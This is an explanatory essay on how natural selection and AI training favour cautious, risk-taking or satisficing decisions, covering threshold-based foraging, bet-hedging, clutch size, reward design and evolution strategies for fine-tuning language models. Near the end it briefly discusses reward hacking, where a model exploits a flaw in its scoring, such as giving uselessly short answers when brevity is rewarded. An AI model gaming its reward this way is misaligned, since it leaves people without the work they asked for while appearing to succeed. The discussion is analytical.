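People tend to behave this way in laboratory games. Players who need a minimum number of points to earn a bonus take fewer risks when they have enough and more when they don't. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023), falling below a threshold led players to steal from one another. But they could lose only a small bonus, and the experimenters had told them where the threshold was.

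De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for the pattern in ordinary life by surveying 472 British and French adults monthly for up to a year. They asked them to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and certain sums from €100 to €700. The table compares all the answers with those from the poorest 5%. "Avoiders" refused every gamble, even when the certain sum was €100. "Takers" chose the gamble at least five times out of seven, so takers whose choices were consistent preferred it even to a certain €500.

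| Answers | Avoiders | Takers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Poorest 5%, by income relative to unavoidable costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Poorest 5%, by people's own sense of security | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Extreme risk avoidance and extreme risk taking were both more common among the poorest people, though the increase in risk taking was statistically significant only when poverty was measured by people's own judgments of their security. Each person answered up to 12 times, so there were far fewer people than answers.

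The model also predicts that willingness to gamble falls as resources shrink, then rises again below the threshold. De Courson and colleagues found this V-shape when they used people's own assessments and fitted two straight lines. Only 3.9% of the answers were below the turning point. They didn't find the V-shape with the income measure, and a smooth curve did not fit significantly better than a single straight line.

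People may know better than a researcher how close they are to disaster, because they consider their savings and expected expenses. But participants estimated how likely they were to become destitute or lose their home or job, so general alarm could have affected both their estimates and their choices about gambles. The gambles were also hypothetical.

Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, in *Living on the Edge* (2026), surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France. Most of those just above the threshold were cautious. Risky or antisocial acts such as stealing came up only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Many people in difficulty relied on family, friends or institutions, so their own income was a poor guide to how close they were to the threshold. The evidence is therefore better for caution among people who can just manage than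 for gambling among those who can't, partly because these samples included few people who couldn't manage.

### What a threshold implies about caution

Some psychologists call the theory behind these experiments a theory of satisficing because the animal's goal is to meet a need. Houston and Rosenström disagree, because most of the models assume that animals maximize reproductive value, their expected future contribution to the population. In these models, an animal is content with any amount above the threshold only at the very end of the period. An animal that has to survive several days should want more than the minimum today, because a bird that barely lasts the night starts the next morning with almost no energy. The value of energy then follows a curve instead of a sharp step, and each extra bit of food adds less value than the last but always adds some. This is another reason to doubt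 Carmel and Ben-Haim's assumption that energy beyond the requirement has no value.

Robust satisficing agrees with the energy budget rule about animals that expect to get enough food. Ben-Haim's robustness formula is the estimate minus the requirement, all divided by the likely error. This is the z-score with its sign reversed, provided that the likely error the animal assumes equals the real standard deviation. Given the sites with means of 110 and 130, the robust satisficer and the survival maximizer both choose the one with a mean of 110.

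The two approaches differ when the animal expects to fall short. Robustness is then zero for every option, as in the patch-leaving model, so a robust satisficer has no reason to prefer either site with a mean of 90, even though survival is over 13 times as likely at the more variable one. If the means are equal and the distributions are normal, the bird doesn't need exact probabilities to choose the better site. It only needs to know that it expects to fall short and which site varies more. Robust satisficing would need an additional rule that recommends gambling in this case.

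A survival threshold favors caution only when an animal expects to reach it. Even then, a moderate gamble can be better if breeding requires more energy than survival does. Caution can also be better without a threshold, when extra food brings diminishing returns or when bad years affect a whole lineage at once.

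## What natural selection rewards over many generations

Ben-Haim claims that robust satisficers tend to dominate in evolution, but whether they do depends on how lineages grow over many generations. Biologists already have a theory of which lineages win when conditions change from year to year. Under this theory, selection favors caution in some circumstances, mainly when bad luck strikes a whole lineage at once, but it doesn't favor settling for an outcome that is good enough.

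### Growth that multiplies

Suppose one type of annual animal, A, multiplies by 1.5 every year. Another, B, multiplies by 4 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. B's average growth factor is 2.25, higher than A's. But after 20 years, ten good and ten bad, A has grown about 3,300-fold (1.5²⁰) and B only about 1,000-fold (4¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰).

B falls behind because a good year and a bad year together only double its numbers, while A's numbers multiply by 2.25 over the same two years. Long-run growth depends on geometric mean fitness, which is the nth root of the product of n yearly growth factors. The geometric mean is 1.5 for A and √2, or about 1.41, for B. If a type has any chance of leaving no offspring in a year, its geometric mean fitness is zero, however well it does in other years.

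A's advantage can take a very long time to show. If good and bad years come at random, B is still ahead of A after 20 years in about 41% of cases, because it needs only 11 good years to be ahead. That share falls to about 22% after 200 years and 4% after 1,000.

Brennan and Lo (2011) derive a kind of risk premium from this in *The Origin of Behavior*. A lineage whose members each have three offspring for certain outgrows one with an even chance of two or four, because 3 × 3 is more than 2 × 4. For the gamble to match that growth, its better outcome would have to be 4.5 offspring, which would raise the gamble's average to 3.25.

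### Shared luck and individual luck

The example assumes that all B animals have the same luck in the same year. If each has its own luck, about half of a large population does well every year, and B multiplies by 2.25 each year. After 20 years B has grown 11 million-fold and far outnumbers A. The economist Arthur Robson drew this distinction in 1996, and Brennan and Lo prove a general version of it. When risks are independent across individuals and the population is large, the behavior with the highest average number of offspring wins, however variable its results. The geometric mean of the yearly outcomes determines which behavior wins only when individuals share the same risk.

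Most real risks are partly shared, and a little independence between animals' outcomes can reverse the result. Suppose a small fraction of B animals do badly in each good year and the same fraction do well in each bad year. A then stays ahead only if that fraction is below about 2%. The threshold is so low partly because A's lead was small to begin with, but the example shows that variable weather does not necessarily favor caution.

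The distinction also changes which choice is better for the breeding bird in Ben-Haim's survival model. The bird can stay at a site it knows, or move to a better-looking one where it faces a 2.3% risk of death but lays about twice as many eggs. If each bird that moves finds a different site, the deaths are independent, and a lineage of birds that move grows nearly twice as fast as one of birds that stay. If they all move to the same site, one bad day kills them all, and the lineage has only about a 10% chance of lasting 100 breeding seasons. The ranking from Ben-Haim's theorem is the same in both cases, because the theorem concerns one bird's chance of surviving the night.

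Writers on animal behavior often skip this step. Houston and Rosenström criticize several papers that infer an animal's attitude to risk from how variable its habitat is. One argued that chimpanzees should gamble more than bonobos because chimpanzees face uncertain food supplies. Another argued that lemurs should avoid gambles because they evolved in Madagascar's unpredictable environment. These arguments reach opposite conclusions from the same premise. Houston and Rosenström expect animals in variable habitats to evolve ways of coping, such as hoarding food or using less energy, which need not involve any preference about variability.

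### Bet-hedging

A lineage exposed to shared risk can do better by mixing A and B than by using either alone. If each newborn becomes an A or a B with equal probability, whatever its parent was, the lineage multiplies by 2.75 in good years and stays the same size in bad ones. Over the same 20 years, it grows about 24,700-fold, more than seven times as much as A alone.

Biologists usually define bet-hedging as a strategy that lowers the variance of fitness and spreads as a result, even though it also lowers average fitness (Starrfelt and Kokko 2012, *Bet-hedging*). The standard example, which Dan Cohen analyzed in 1966, is a desert plant whose seeds don't all germinate in the first year. Suppose that half of all years are wet, that a seed that germinates leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. A plant whose seeds all germinate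 has the highest average fitness, but its line dies out in the first dry year. Long-run growth is highest, at about 57% a year, when about 45% of seeds germinate each year.

In 1987, Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann compared four imaginary plants in an environment where wet and dry years are equally common. Starrfelt and Kokko reproduce their figures, which are relative numbers of offspring.

| Type of plant | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
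|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed (44% dry-year specialists, 56% wet-year specialists) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average success of the four types, but its worst year is better than any other type's worst year, and it displaces both specialists. This is the part of the theory that most favors Ben-Haim. But the mixed type outcompetes the generalist. If the two start out equally common, the mixed type is about 3.7 times as numerous after 100 years, although its individual members are all specialists and many of them do badly every year.

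Starrfelt and Kokko explain the two ways of hedging with an approximation:

geometric mean ≈ average − (correlation × variance) / (2 × average)

The variance here is how much one individual's success varies, and the correlation measures how far members of the lineage succeed and fail together. The generalist reduces the variance, which biologists call conservative bet-hedging. The mixed type mainly reduces the correlation, which they call diversified bet-hedging. (The approximation is only good for small fluctuations. It gives type B a geometric mean of 1.57, which would wrongly put it ahead of A.)

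A robust satisficer considers only its own margin for error, so it can reduce the variance in its own success but has no reason to reduce the correlation between its success and that of its relatives. If all members of a lineage share the same estimates and requirement, they make the same choice and may fail together. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, note that the generalist never outperformed the diversified type in earlier models with two kinds of environment.

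Behavior that spreads risk can easily be mistaken for bet-hedging. Some female frogs spread their eggs over several nests, but Starrfelt and Kokko point out that in one study these frogs had more surviving offspring on average, which is enough to explain the habit. And if nests fail independently in a large population, spreading the eggs has almost no benefit of its own, because the failures and successes of different mothers already cancel out. A convincing test of bet-hedging has to show that the behavior lowers average fitness and that the benefit of reducing a shared risk outweighs that loss.

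The carrot cyst nematode, a parasitic worm with a narrow range of host plants, is a promising candidate. Its young can't predict when a host will grow nearby. They wait in the soil inside a cyst, which can survive for more than ten years, and a large proportion hatch only in the presence of chemicals from a host's roots. In *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025) concluded from laboratory hatching tests that the species hedges its bets by spreading its hatching over time. The worms plausibly share the risk, since every worm that hatches in a field without carrots starves. But hatching tests alone can't measure the other half of the definition, because what a worm loses and gains by waiting depends on how often carrots return to the field.

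Genetically identical animals differ in their behavior, and *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* considers whether this variation is also a form of bet-hedging. If so, some foragers that seem to choose badly in an experiment may belong to lineages that do well because their members choose differently from one another.

### Clutch size and the cliff edge

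The best-known argument that birds hedge their bets concerns the number of eggs they lay. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack proposed that a bird lays the number that produces the most fledged young. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, reviewed experiments that tested this by adding or removing young. In most of them, the natural clutch was the most productive size or a little smaller.

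In 1987, Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins used records of great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, to argue that large broods do especially badly in poor years, so a somewhat smaller clutch has a higher geometric mean even though it produces fewer surviving young on average.

A second reason for laying fewer eggs applies even if every year is the same. Suppose that the number of surviving young rises steadily with clutch size, from 5.5 for seven eggs to 7 for ten, then falls to 3 for eleven because the parents can no longer feed them all. A bird that always laid exactly the number it aimed for should aim for ten. But if it is equally likely to lay one egg too few, the right number or one too many, aiming for ten gives an average of 5.5 surviving young and aiming for nine gives 6.5. The bird does better to aim below ten because an eleventh egg reduces the number of survivors far more than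 stopping at nine does. Biologists call this pattern cliff-edged fitness, and *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* uses it to explain why selection can favor traits that look suboptimal.

Haaland and colleagues separate these two kinds of caution. They call the second one insurance, because it maximizes average fitness once one allows for error. In winter, for example, small birds store more fat where the temperature varies more. Bet-hedging is any further caution that lowers average fitness but raises geometric mean fitness. To see both, suppose caterpillars are scarce in one year out of ten.

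| Clutch the bird aims for | Young in ordinary years | Young in bad years | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.80 | 5.76 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.00 | 5.61 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.05 | 4.64 |

The move from ten to nine is insurance, and the further move to eight is bet-hedging. In Haaland and colleagues' model, the best amount of insurance grows quickly with the size of the errors. In one example, quadrupling the random variation in a trait put the best aim about ten times as far from the peak.

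Insurance looks a lot like robust satisficing, since both leave a margin for error, but they set that margin differently. The insured bird weighs the young it would lose by overshooting against those it gives up by aiming low, while the robust satisficer makes the margin as large as it can while still expecting enough young. If four young were enough, the robust satisficer might aim well below eight.

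The great tit evidence is less clear than it once seemed. In *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs*, Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 58 years of records from the same woods, covering 7,287 broods. They found that the relationship between brood size and chick weight was mostly stable from year to year and had little to do with harshness. Boyce and Perrins's explanation would be most convincing if large broods produced especially light chicks in harsh years. However, heavier chicks were more likely than lighter ones to join the breeding population, but only in harsh conditions. Large broods might therefore still suffer more in bad years because being light matters more then, even if their chicks are no lighter than usual.

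These are correlations between mothers, so they may understate the harm of a large brood, because a mother with a good territory can have both many chicks and heavy ones. Bliard and colleagues also did not compare geometric means, so their results weaken the support for Boyce and Perrins's explanation without ruling it out.

A rival explanation for small clutches doesn't involve variable years. A bird that raises a large brood may be less likely to survive until the next season, or may breed later or lay fewer eggs if it survives. Godfray and colleagues explain that any of these effects favors clutches smaller than the most productive size. Most birds that lay slightly fewer eggs than that could therefore be maximizing their lifetime output.

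### Simulations in which attitudes to risk evolve

Caution can also spread without any shared risk if the population is small. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, describe a population of two, in which each animal's chance of being the parent of any newborn is proportional to its food. If one animal always gets 10 units and the other gets 5 or 15 with equal probability, the cautious animal's chance is 10/15 when its rival is unlucky and 10/25 when its rival is lucky, an average of 53%. The gambler gains less from good luck than it loses from bad because its extra food also increases the total by which its share is divided.

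The geneticist John Gillespie worked out the general rule in the 1970s. When individuals' risks are independent, a type's effective fitness is roughly its average number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size. The variance term becomes negligible as the population grows. For example, suppose a risk-taking animal leaves either no offspring or 2.02, with equal probability, while a cautious one always leaves one. The risk-taker averages 1% more offspring, which is enough to give it the advantage in any population of more than about 100.

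Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) tested the effect in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* by simulating the evolution of gambling strategies. Each agent inherited a number, χ, between 0 and 1, and gambled once in its life. It won a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise got nothing. An agent with χ = 1 always got 1, while one with χ = 0.1 had a 10% chance of getting 10. The average payoff was 1 for every strategy, so only the variance differed. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring received a new χ at random. Hintze and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 generations each time.

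In populations of 100, χ averaged 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected if selection had ignored variance. Populations of 50 also became clearly cautious, while populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference. Hintze and colleagues then divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128. Caution evolved again, even when half of each group moved to other groups every generation, because agents still competed for places only within their current group.

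Caution also depended on high stakes. It disappeared as Hintze and colleagues increased the guaranteed payoff added to every agent's winnings, and it faded when agents gambled many times in a lifetime, so that their luck averaged out. In small populations, some preference for caution remained even when agents gambled ten times in a lifetime.

Hintze and colleagues suggest that people may dislike risk because their ancestors lived in groups of about 150 and faced rare, decisive gambles, such as competing for a mate. This is possible, but their simulation gives every gamble the same average payoff. In groups that size, an average payoff about 1% higher would have outweighed the variance of a gamble between nothing and double.

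The results apply even less to foraging, because an animal makes thousands of feeding decisions. Kolodny and Stern found that with ten decisions per lifetime, the cautious type no longer had a detectable advantage in a population of 100. They conclude that the long-run effect of variance on reproduction probably doesn't explain how animals respond to variable food, although the danger of starving in the short term might.

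Kolodny and Stern's simulations differ from Hintze and colleagues' on the effect of population size. When the simulations started with equal numbers of cautious agents and gamblers, the cautious type took over in 53–56% of runs, whether the population was 10 or 1,000. Kolodny and Stern attribute the difference in results to small differences between the models. Mutation is probably one of them. The benefit of caution shrinks as the population grows, but one type also takes longer to replace the other, so the smaller benefit has more time to act. In a large population, Hintze and colleagues' random mutations would erase this small benefit before it could build up.

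### When rivals set the threshold

In these simulations, an agent's number of offspring is proportional to the food it gets. Kolodny and Stern also tried a rule under which only the best-fed agents breed, and each has the same number of offspring. Something like this happens in red deer and wild turkeys, where a few males father most of the young.

If cautious animals always get 10 and gamblers get either 5 or 15, which strategy selection favors depends on how many animals can breed. If the top 75% breed, they include every cautious animal and the lucky gamblers, and selection favors caution. If only the top 10% breed, nearly all the breeders are lucky gamblers, and the cautious animals leave almost no offspring despite their steady payoff. This is the energy budget rule again, except that the threshold depends on how well the animal's rivals do.

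The odds of the gamble matter too. Suppose the gamble yields 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, which has the same average and variance as before, and the top 20% of animals breed. If half the population gambles, the winners make up only 5% of all animals, and cautious animals fill the other 15%. In Kolodny and Stern's simulations of this case, caution won in nearly all runs. They conclude that no simple rule based on the threshold alone predicts which attitude to risk will evolve.

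Some thresholds don't depend on rivals. Female vipers and albatrosses, for example, breed only once they reach a certain body condition. They have a definite requirement to meet, as in Carmel and Ben-Haim's model.

### The cost of stopping at enough

Extra food usually helps even an animal that has met its requirement. Suppose that satisficers in a stable population stop feeding once they have enough to survive and raise one surviving offspring each. A rival type keeps feeding and turns the surplus into 5% more surviving offspring. If the rivals start as 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about 94 generations. Because the population has a limited number of places and the rivals' young fill more of them every generation, the satisficers eventually disappear, even though each of them reliably got enough food.

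Satisficers could keep up with improving rivals by raising their requirement. But they would have to go on raising it until no further gain was possible, at which point they would be behaving like maximizers.

Satisficers could keep pace with their rivals if occasional disasters killed many of the rivals at once. The rivals' 5% annual advantage compounds to a factor of 2.65 over 20 years, so a disaster once every 20 years would cancel it if it killed 62% of the rivals and spared the satisficers. If the same number of deaths were spread evenly over the years, about 3% of the rivals would die each year, and they would still gain on the satisficers by about 1.7% a year.

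Stopping early is also harmless if the surplus has no use. Brennan and Lo assume that an animal below a subsistence level has no offspring, and that the number it can have is limited however much food it has. Close to that maximum, more food makes little difference, and even a small danger in getting it is a good reason to stop. A satisficer whose requirement happened to be near the maximum would do about as well as a maximizer. This defense of satisficing depends on where the requirement lies, and selection would favor animals that stop when another meal is no longer worth the danger.

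### Whether lower variance amounts to satisficing

Geometric mean fitness sets no minimum requirement, though defenders of robust satisficing might still count bet-hedging as support because successful lineages give up some average fitness for reliability. It is a growth rate, and the lineage with the highest one wins in the long run. A type that multiplied by 1.6 every year would displace type A, which multiplies by 1.5, even though both are growing. A satisficer that required only that its numbers not fall would have no reason to prefer one type to the other.

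A robust satisficer would prefer the type that grows by 1.6, because that type leaves more room for error. But it would also choose A over the half-and-half mixture of A and B, which has no margin because it only just holds its numbers in bad years. Yet the mixture grows faster, by about 66% a year against A's 50%. Selection favors reducing variance only as far as this raises a lineage's growth rate, whereas a robust satisficer keeps adding to its margin after that point.

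A threshold enters the theory when a lineage is small enough to die out. Suppose a lineage of eight animals multiplies by 4.2 in good years and by 0.25 in bad ones, with equal probability. Its geometric mean growth factor is 1.025, slightly higher than that of a lineage that multiplies by 1.02 every year. But two bad years in a row would reduce the eight animals to half an animal, so the lineage has a one-in-four chance of dying out within two years, a risk the steadier lineage does not face.

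*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) argues more generally that a lineage's chance of survival depends not only on its geometric-mean fitness but also on how much its growth varies and on the details of the model. The paper cites work by Weissman and colleagues in which population size could change which type was more likely to take over. This happened at a population size of about 100 when the types' geometric means differed by about 0.01.

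This is the best support for Ben-Haim's claim from selection theory, because a small lineage has to avoid extinction before its long-run growth rate can matter. But only the lineage as a whole has to survive, and it can do so by having some members take risks that others avoid. Once a lineage is large, a few more animals barely change its chance of dying out, but faster growth still lets it displace its rivals.

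## Which decision styles training selects for in AI systems

Developers train AI systems by keeping what scores well and discarding what scores badly. This process resembles natural selection, but it may not favor the same decision styles, because a failure in training rarely ends anything like a lineage and developers decide what counts as success. Whether training produces a cautious or a risk-taking system depends largely on how developers score it.

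### How training differs from natural selection

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient-based methods estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the expected reward, then adjust the weights slightly to increase it. Evolution strategies make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each one and shift the original's weights toward those of the copies that did best. Developers also save versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and choose among them.

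| Process | What varies | What earns a good score | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Surviving offspring | The animal's line may end |
| Gradient-based reinforcement learning | The actions one network tries | Reward | The network becomes less likely to repeat the action |
| Evolution strategies | Random changes to the weights | Average reward of the altered copies | The original moves away from the change |
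| Choice among checkpoints | Saved versions of a network | Test results and developers' judgment | Developers drop the version, but can return to an earlier one |

A simulated bird can starve thousands of times in training. After each death, the program starts a new episode (one full attempt at the task) with the same network, slightly adjusted. A bird that starves loses only the reward it would have collected in the rest of that episode. Because the updates average over many separate episodes, training resembles evolution in a large population whose members face independent risks. Both favor the behavior with the highest average payoff, however much its results vary. The argument that bad years favor cautious lineages therefore doesn't carry over directly. Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of the network) is closer to the survival or extinction of a lineage, since a rejected checkpoint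 has no successors unless the developers go back to it.

AI training also has a different starting point from natural selection. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current models first learn from a vast amount of human text, which probably gives them human-like concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, early on. The essay counts this among many disanalogies with natural selection. That text also includes a great deal about budgets, safety margins and settling for good enough, and a model learns from it before anyone rewards it for a decision. If the model later satisfices, it may have learned to do so from human writing.

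### How the scoring rule changes the choice

Suppose a system can choose between a safe policy that always yields 6 and a risky one that yields 0 or 14 with equal probability. The table shows each policy's average reward under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Safe policy | Risky policy | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals the yield | 6 | 7 | Risky |
| 1 for a yield of at least 5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
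| 1 for a yield of at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |

The policies are the same in every row, and so is the learning method. In the simplest gradient-based method, if the network currently takes the risky option with probability p, the average push toward that option is

p(1 − p) × (average reward of the risky option − average reward of the safe option).

When p is one-half, the push is +0.25 under the first rule, −0.125 under the second and +0.125 under the third. The direction of the push doesn't depend on p, so with enough training the network should almost always take the favored option. The variability of the rewards isn't in the formula, so it doesn't change which option is favored on average, but it does make individual updates noisier, which can slow learning.

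Training on pass/fail scores maximizes the probability of passing, even though it may look like training a satisficer, because pass/fail scoring is again a step-shaped utility. Training will favor a network that passes 95% of the time over one that passes 90% of the time, even if the developers would have been happy with 90%.

Pass/fail scoring does allow satisficing in one way. If the requirement is 5, a policy that always yields 6 gets the same reward as one that always yields 60, so training doesn't push the network to keep collecting once it has enough, or to stop. Whether it stops depends on its starting point, chance and anything else the developers reward.

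The way developers choose among checkpoints can also favor gambling. Suppose five checkpoints always score 6 and five others score 0 or 10 with equal probability, averaging 5. If developers test each checkpoint once and keep the top scorer, they will keep a risky one about 97% of the time, because at least one of the five will probably score 10. If they test each checkpoint 100 times and compare averages, they will keep a risky one less than 10% of the time. Kolodny and Stern's simulations favored gamblers for a similar reason when only the best-fed few could breed.

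### When failure ends the rewards

Training resembles survival more closely when a failure cuts off all later rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

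This problem is called non-ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward across many copies of an agent at one moment equals one agent's average reward over a long life. These averages differ for the delivery robot because a wrecked robot receives no further reward.

The example is a good reason not to score each trip separately, but it doesn't show that maximizing expected reward always leads to recklessness. Suppose a training episode consists of a fixed number of trips and ends early if the robot is destroyed. The expected total over n trips is 80n for the safe route and 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) for the direct one. The direct route has the higher total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route does from 23 onward. A robot trained on longer episodes would learn caution without a survival threshold or any concept of robustness, because a destroyed robot loses so much future reward.

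Developers usually also make later rewards count for less. In an endless series of trips, the safe route is better only if each trip counts for more than about 92% as much as the one before. Below that, the direct route is better, so a robot may learn to take a fatal risk even though its training includes the possibility of destruction.

Compounding rewards cause a different problem. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested it with a betting game in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. The agent starts with 100 and decides what fraction of its wealth to bet on each toss of a fair coin. Heads pays 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Betting everything gains 5% a round on average, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical agent that does this loses nearly all its wealth over many rounds.

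They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used gradient-based method, and then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformed wealth learned from data | About 17,500 | About 957,000 |

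Training on plain wealth ruined most of the agents, although the resulting policy did what its objective required. When Baumann and colleagues ran that policy a million times, its average final wealth was about 48,000, higher than the logarithmic policy's average in the table, because a tiny number of agents were extremely lucky.

An agent that maximizes the average logarithm of its wealth maximizes its long-run growth rate, the same quantity that geometric mean fitness measures for a lineage. To do this, it should bet 25% of its wealth each round, which would turn 100 into about 50,000 in the median case after 1,000 rounds. The trained agents fell well short of that, but they had learned to bet only part of their wealth. They had no minimum requirement to meet, so they were cautious without satisficing.

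Extra caution can make an agent do worse. Baumann and colleagues also tried a standard risk-averse transformation of the reward, and the agents learned never to bet, so they kept their 100 but never grew it. Robust satisficing has a similar weakness when it keeps adding to a margin that is already large.

The 2026 review describes another remedy that leaves the rewards unchanged. The agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, carrying its wealth forward, and learns from the whole sequence. Agents that had chosen by the average then switched to the safer option close to the point that maximizes growth. As with the delivery robot, longer episodes made the agent more careful. Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have so far used these remedies only in fairly simple environments. In one test on a simulated arm, for instance, a policy trained on transformed returns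 still worked after the experimenters lengthened one of the arm's links, while the ordinary policy scored close to the minimum.

Rewards compound in investing and in some biological and chemical processes. But a language model's reward for answering one question doesn't normally grow in proportion to its earlier rewards. The betting game is therefore a better guide to agents that manage money or other growing resources than to models that answer separate questions.

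### Robust weights and cautious choices

Robustness can also mean that small changes to a network's weights don't hurt its performance. Biologists have studied the same property in genes. Suppose one type of organism leaves 10 offspring but any mutation is fatal, while another leaves 8 and mutations are harmless. If more than 20% of offspring carry a mutation, the type that leaves 8 grows faster. This effect became known as "survival of the flattest" after Claus Wilke and colleagues studied it in 2001 in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves. The name comes from picturing fitness as height on a map, where a high mutation rate favors a broad plateau over a taller but narrower peak.

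Evolution strategies favor plateaus too, as Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. The method scores a network by the average reward of its randomly altered copies, so it selects for weights whose neighbors also score well. In one test, the reward was high on a ring and zero in the hole at its center. With large changes, the search settled in the middle of the hole, because that position put the most copies on the ring. With very small changes, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method did.

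Lehman and colleagues found a similar effect in networks of about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated walking robot. Networks trained with the evolution strategy withstood random changes to their weights much better than equally skilled networks trained with a gradient-based method or a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm used the same kind of mutation but did not score a network by how well slightly altered copies of it performed.

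None of this makes a network's decisions cautious. A network that always gambles, no matter how much its weights are disturbed, is as robust as possible in this sense. In the earlier example, an evolution strategy that scored the raw yield would select the risky policy, because its average is still 7. It would select the safe policy if gambling required such precise weights that a fifth of the altered copies malfunctioned and earned nothing, because the average would then fall to 5.6. But that would be a response to fragile weights, since a gamble with the same average and less variation would score no higher.

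Carmel and Ben-Haim mean robustness to errors in an animal's beliefs about its food. Evidence that a search method finds flat regions, where small changes to a network's weights barely affect its performance, concerns a different kind of robustness, so it doesn't support their claim about evolution. The two kinds could coincide if changes to the weights acted like errors in the network's estimates, but a researcher would have to show this for the particular network.

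Until recently, most researchers thought evolution strategies could not handle language models, because the models had too many weights to search. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to adjust already trained models for a particular task (fine-tuning), with models of up to 8 billion weights. This took only 30 altered copies in each round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. In the task, Countdown, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

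| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Best result with reinforcement learning (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, so the comparison did not favor evolution. Their work shows that the evolutionary method scales, and it makes the biological analogy more relevant to current models. But the method still maximizes an average. It also rescales the scores in each round, so a copy counts as good only if it beats the average of the other copies. The standard therefore rises as the model improves, much as it does for an animal whose threshold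 depends on its rivals.

Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. They argue that reward hacking is less likely to emerge when training optimizes a population of altered copies rather than a single solution. This is plausible for exploits that depend on precise weights. A crude exploit, such as giving uselessly short answers when the reward is for brevity, might survive most small changes to the weights and so still be selected.

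### Learners designed to satisfice

Some researchers write a requirement into the learning algorithm itself. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Failure is usually measured by regret, which is how far an agent's choices fall short of the best option. The paper instead measures regret against a threshold, so choosing any option whose average reward is above the threshold causes no regret.

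Reverdy and colleagues proved that each of their satisficing bandit problems is equivalent to a bandit problem that researchers had already studied. Most of those earlier problems involve maximizing, which fits the optimizers' view that a precise satisficing rule is usually a maximizing rule for some other quantity. But how the goal is set still affects behavior, because it determines whether an agent samples its options forever or stops after a finite number of tries.

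"Robust satisficing" here means a requirement on the reward an agent receives each time, rather than on its average reward. For example, with a threshold of 5, one policy might give a steady 6 while another averages 7 but sometimes gives less than 5. An agent that looks at averages would accept either policy, but one that looks at individual rewards would prefer the steady 6. This is closer to maximizing the chance of survival than to Ben-Haim's rule, because it depends on the probabilities of different rewards.

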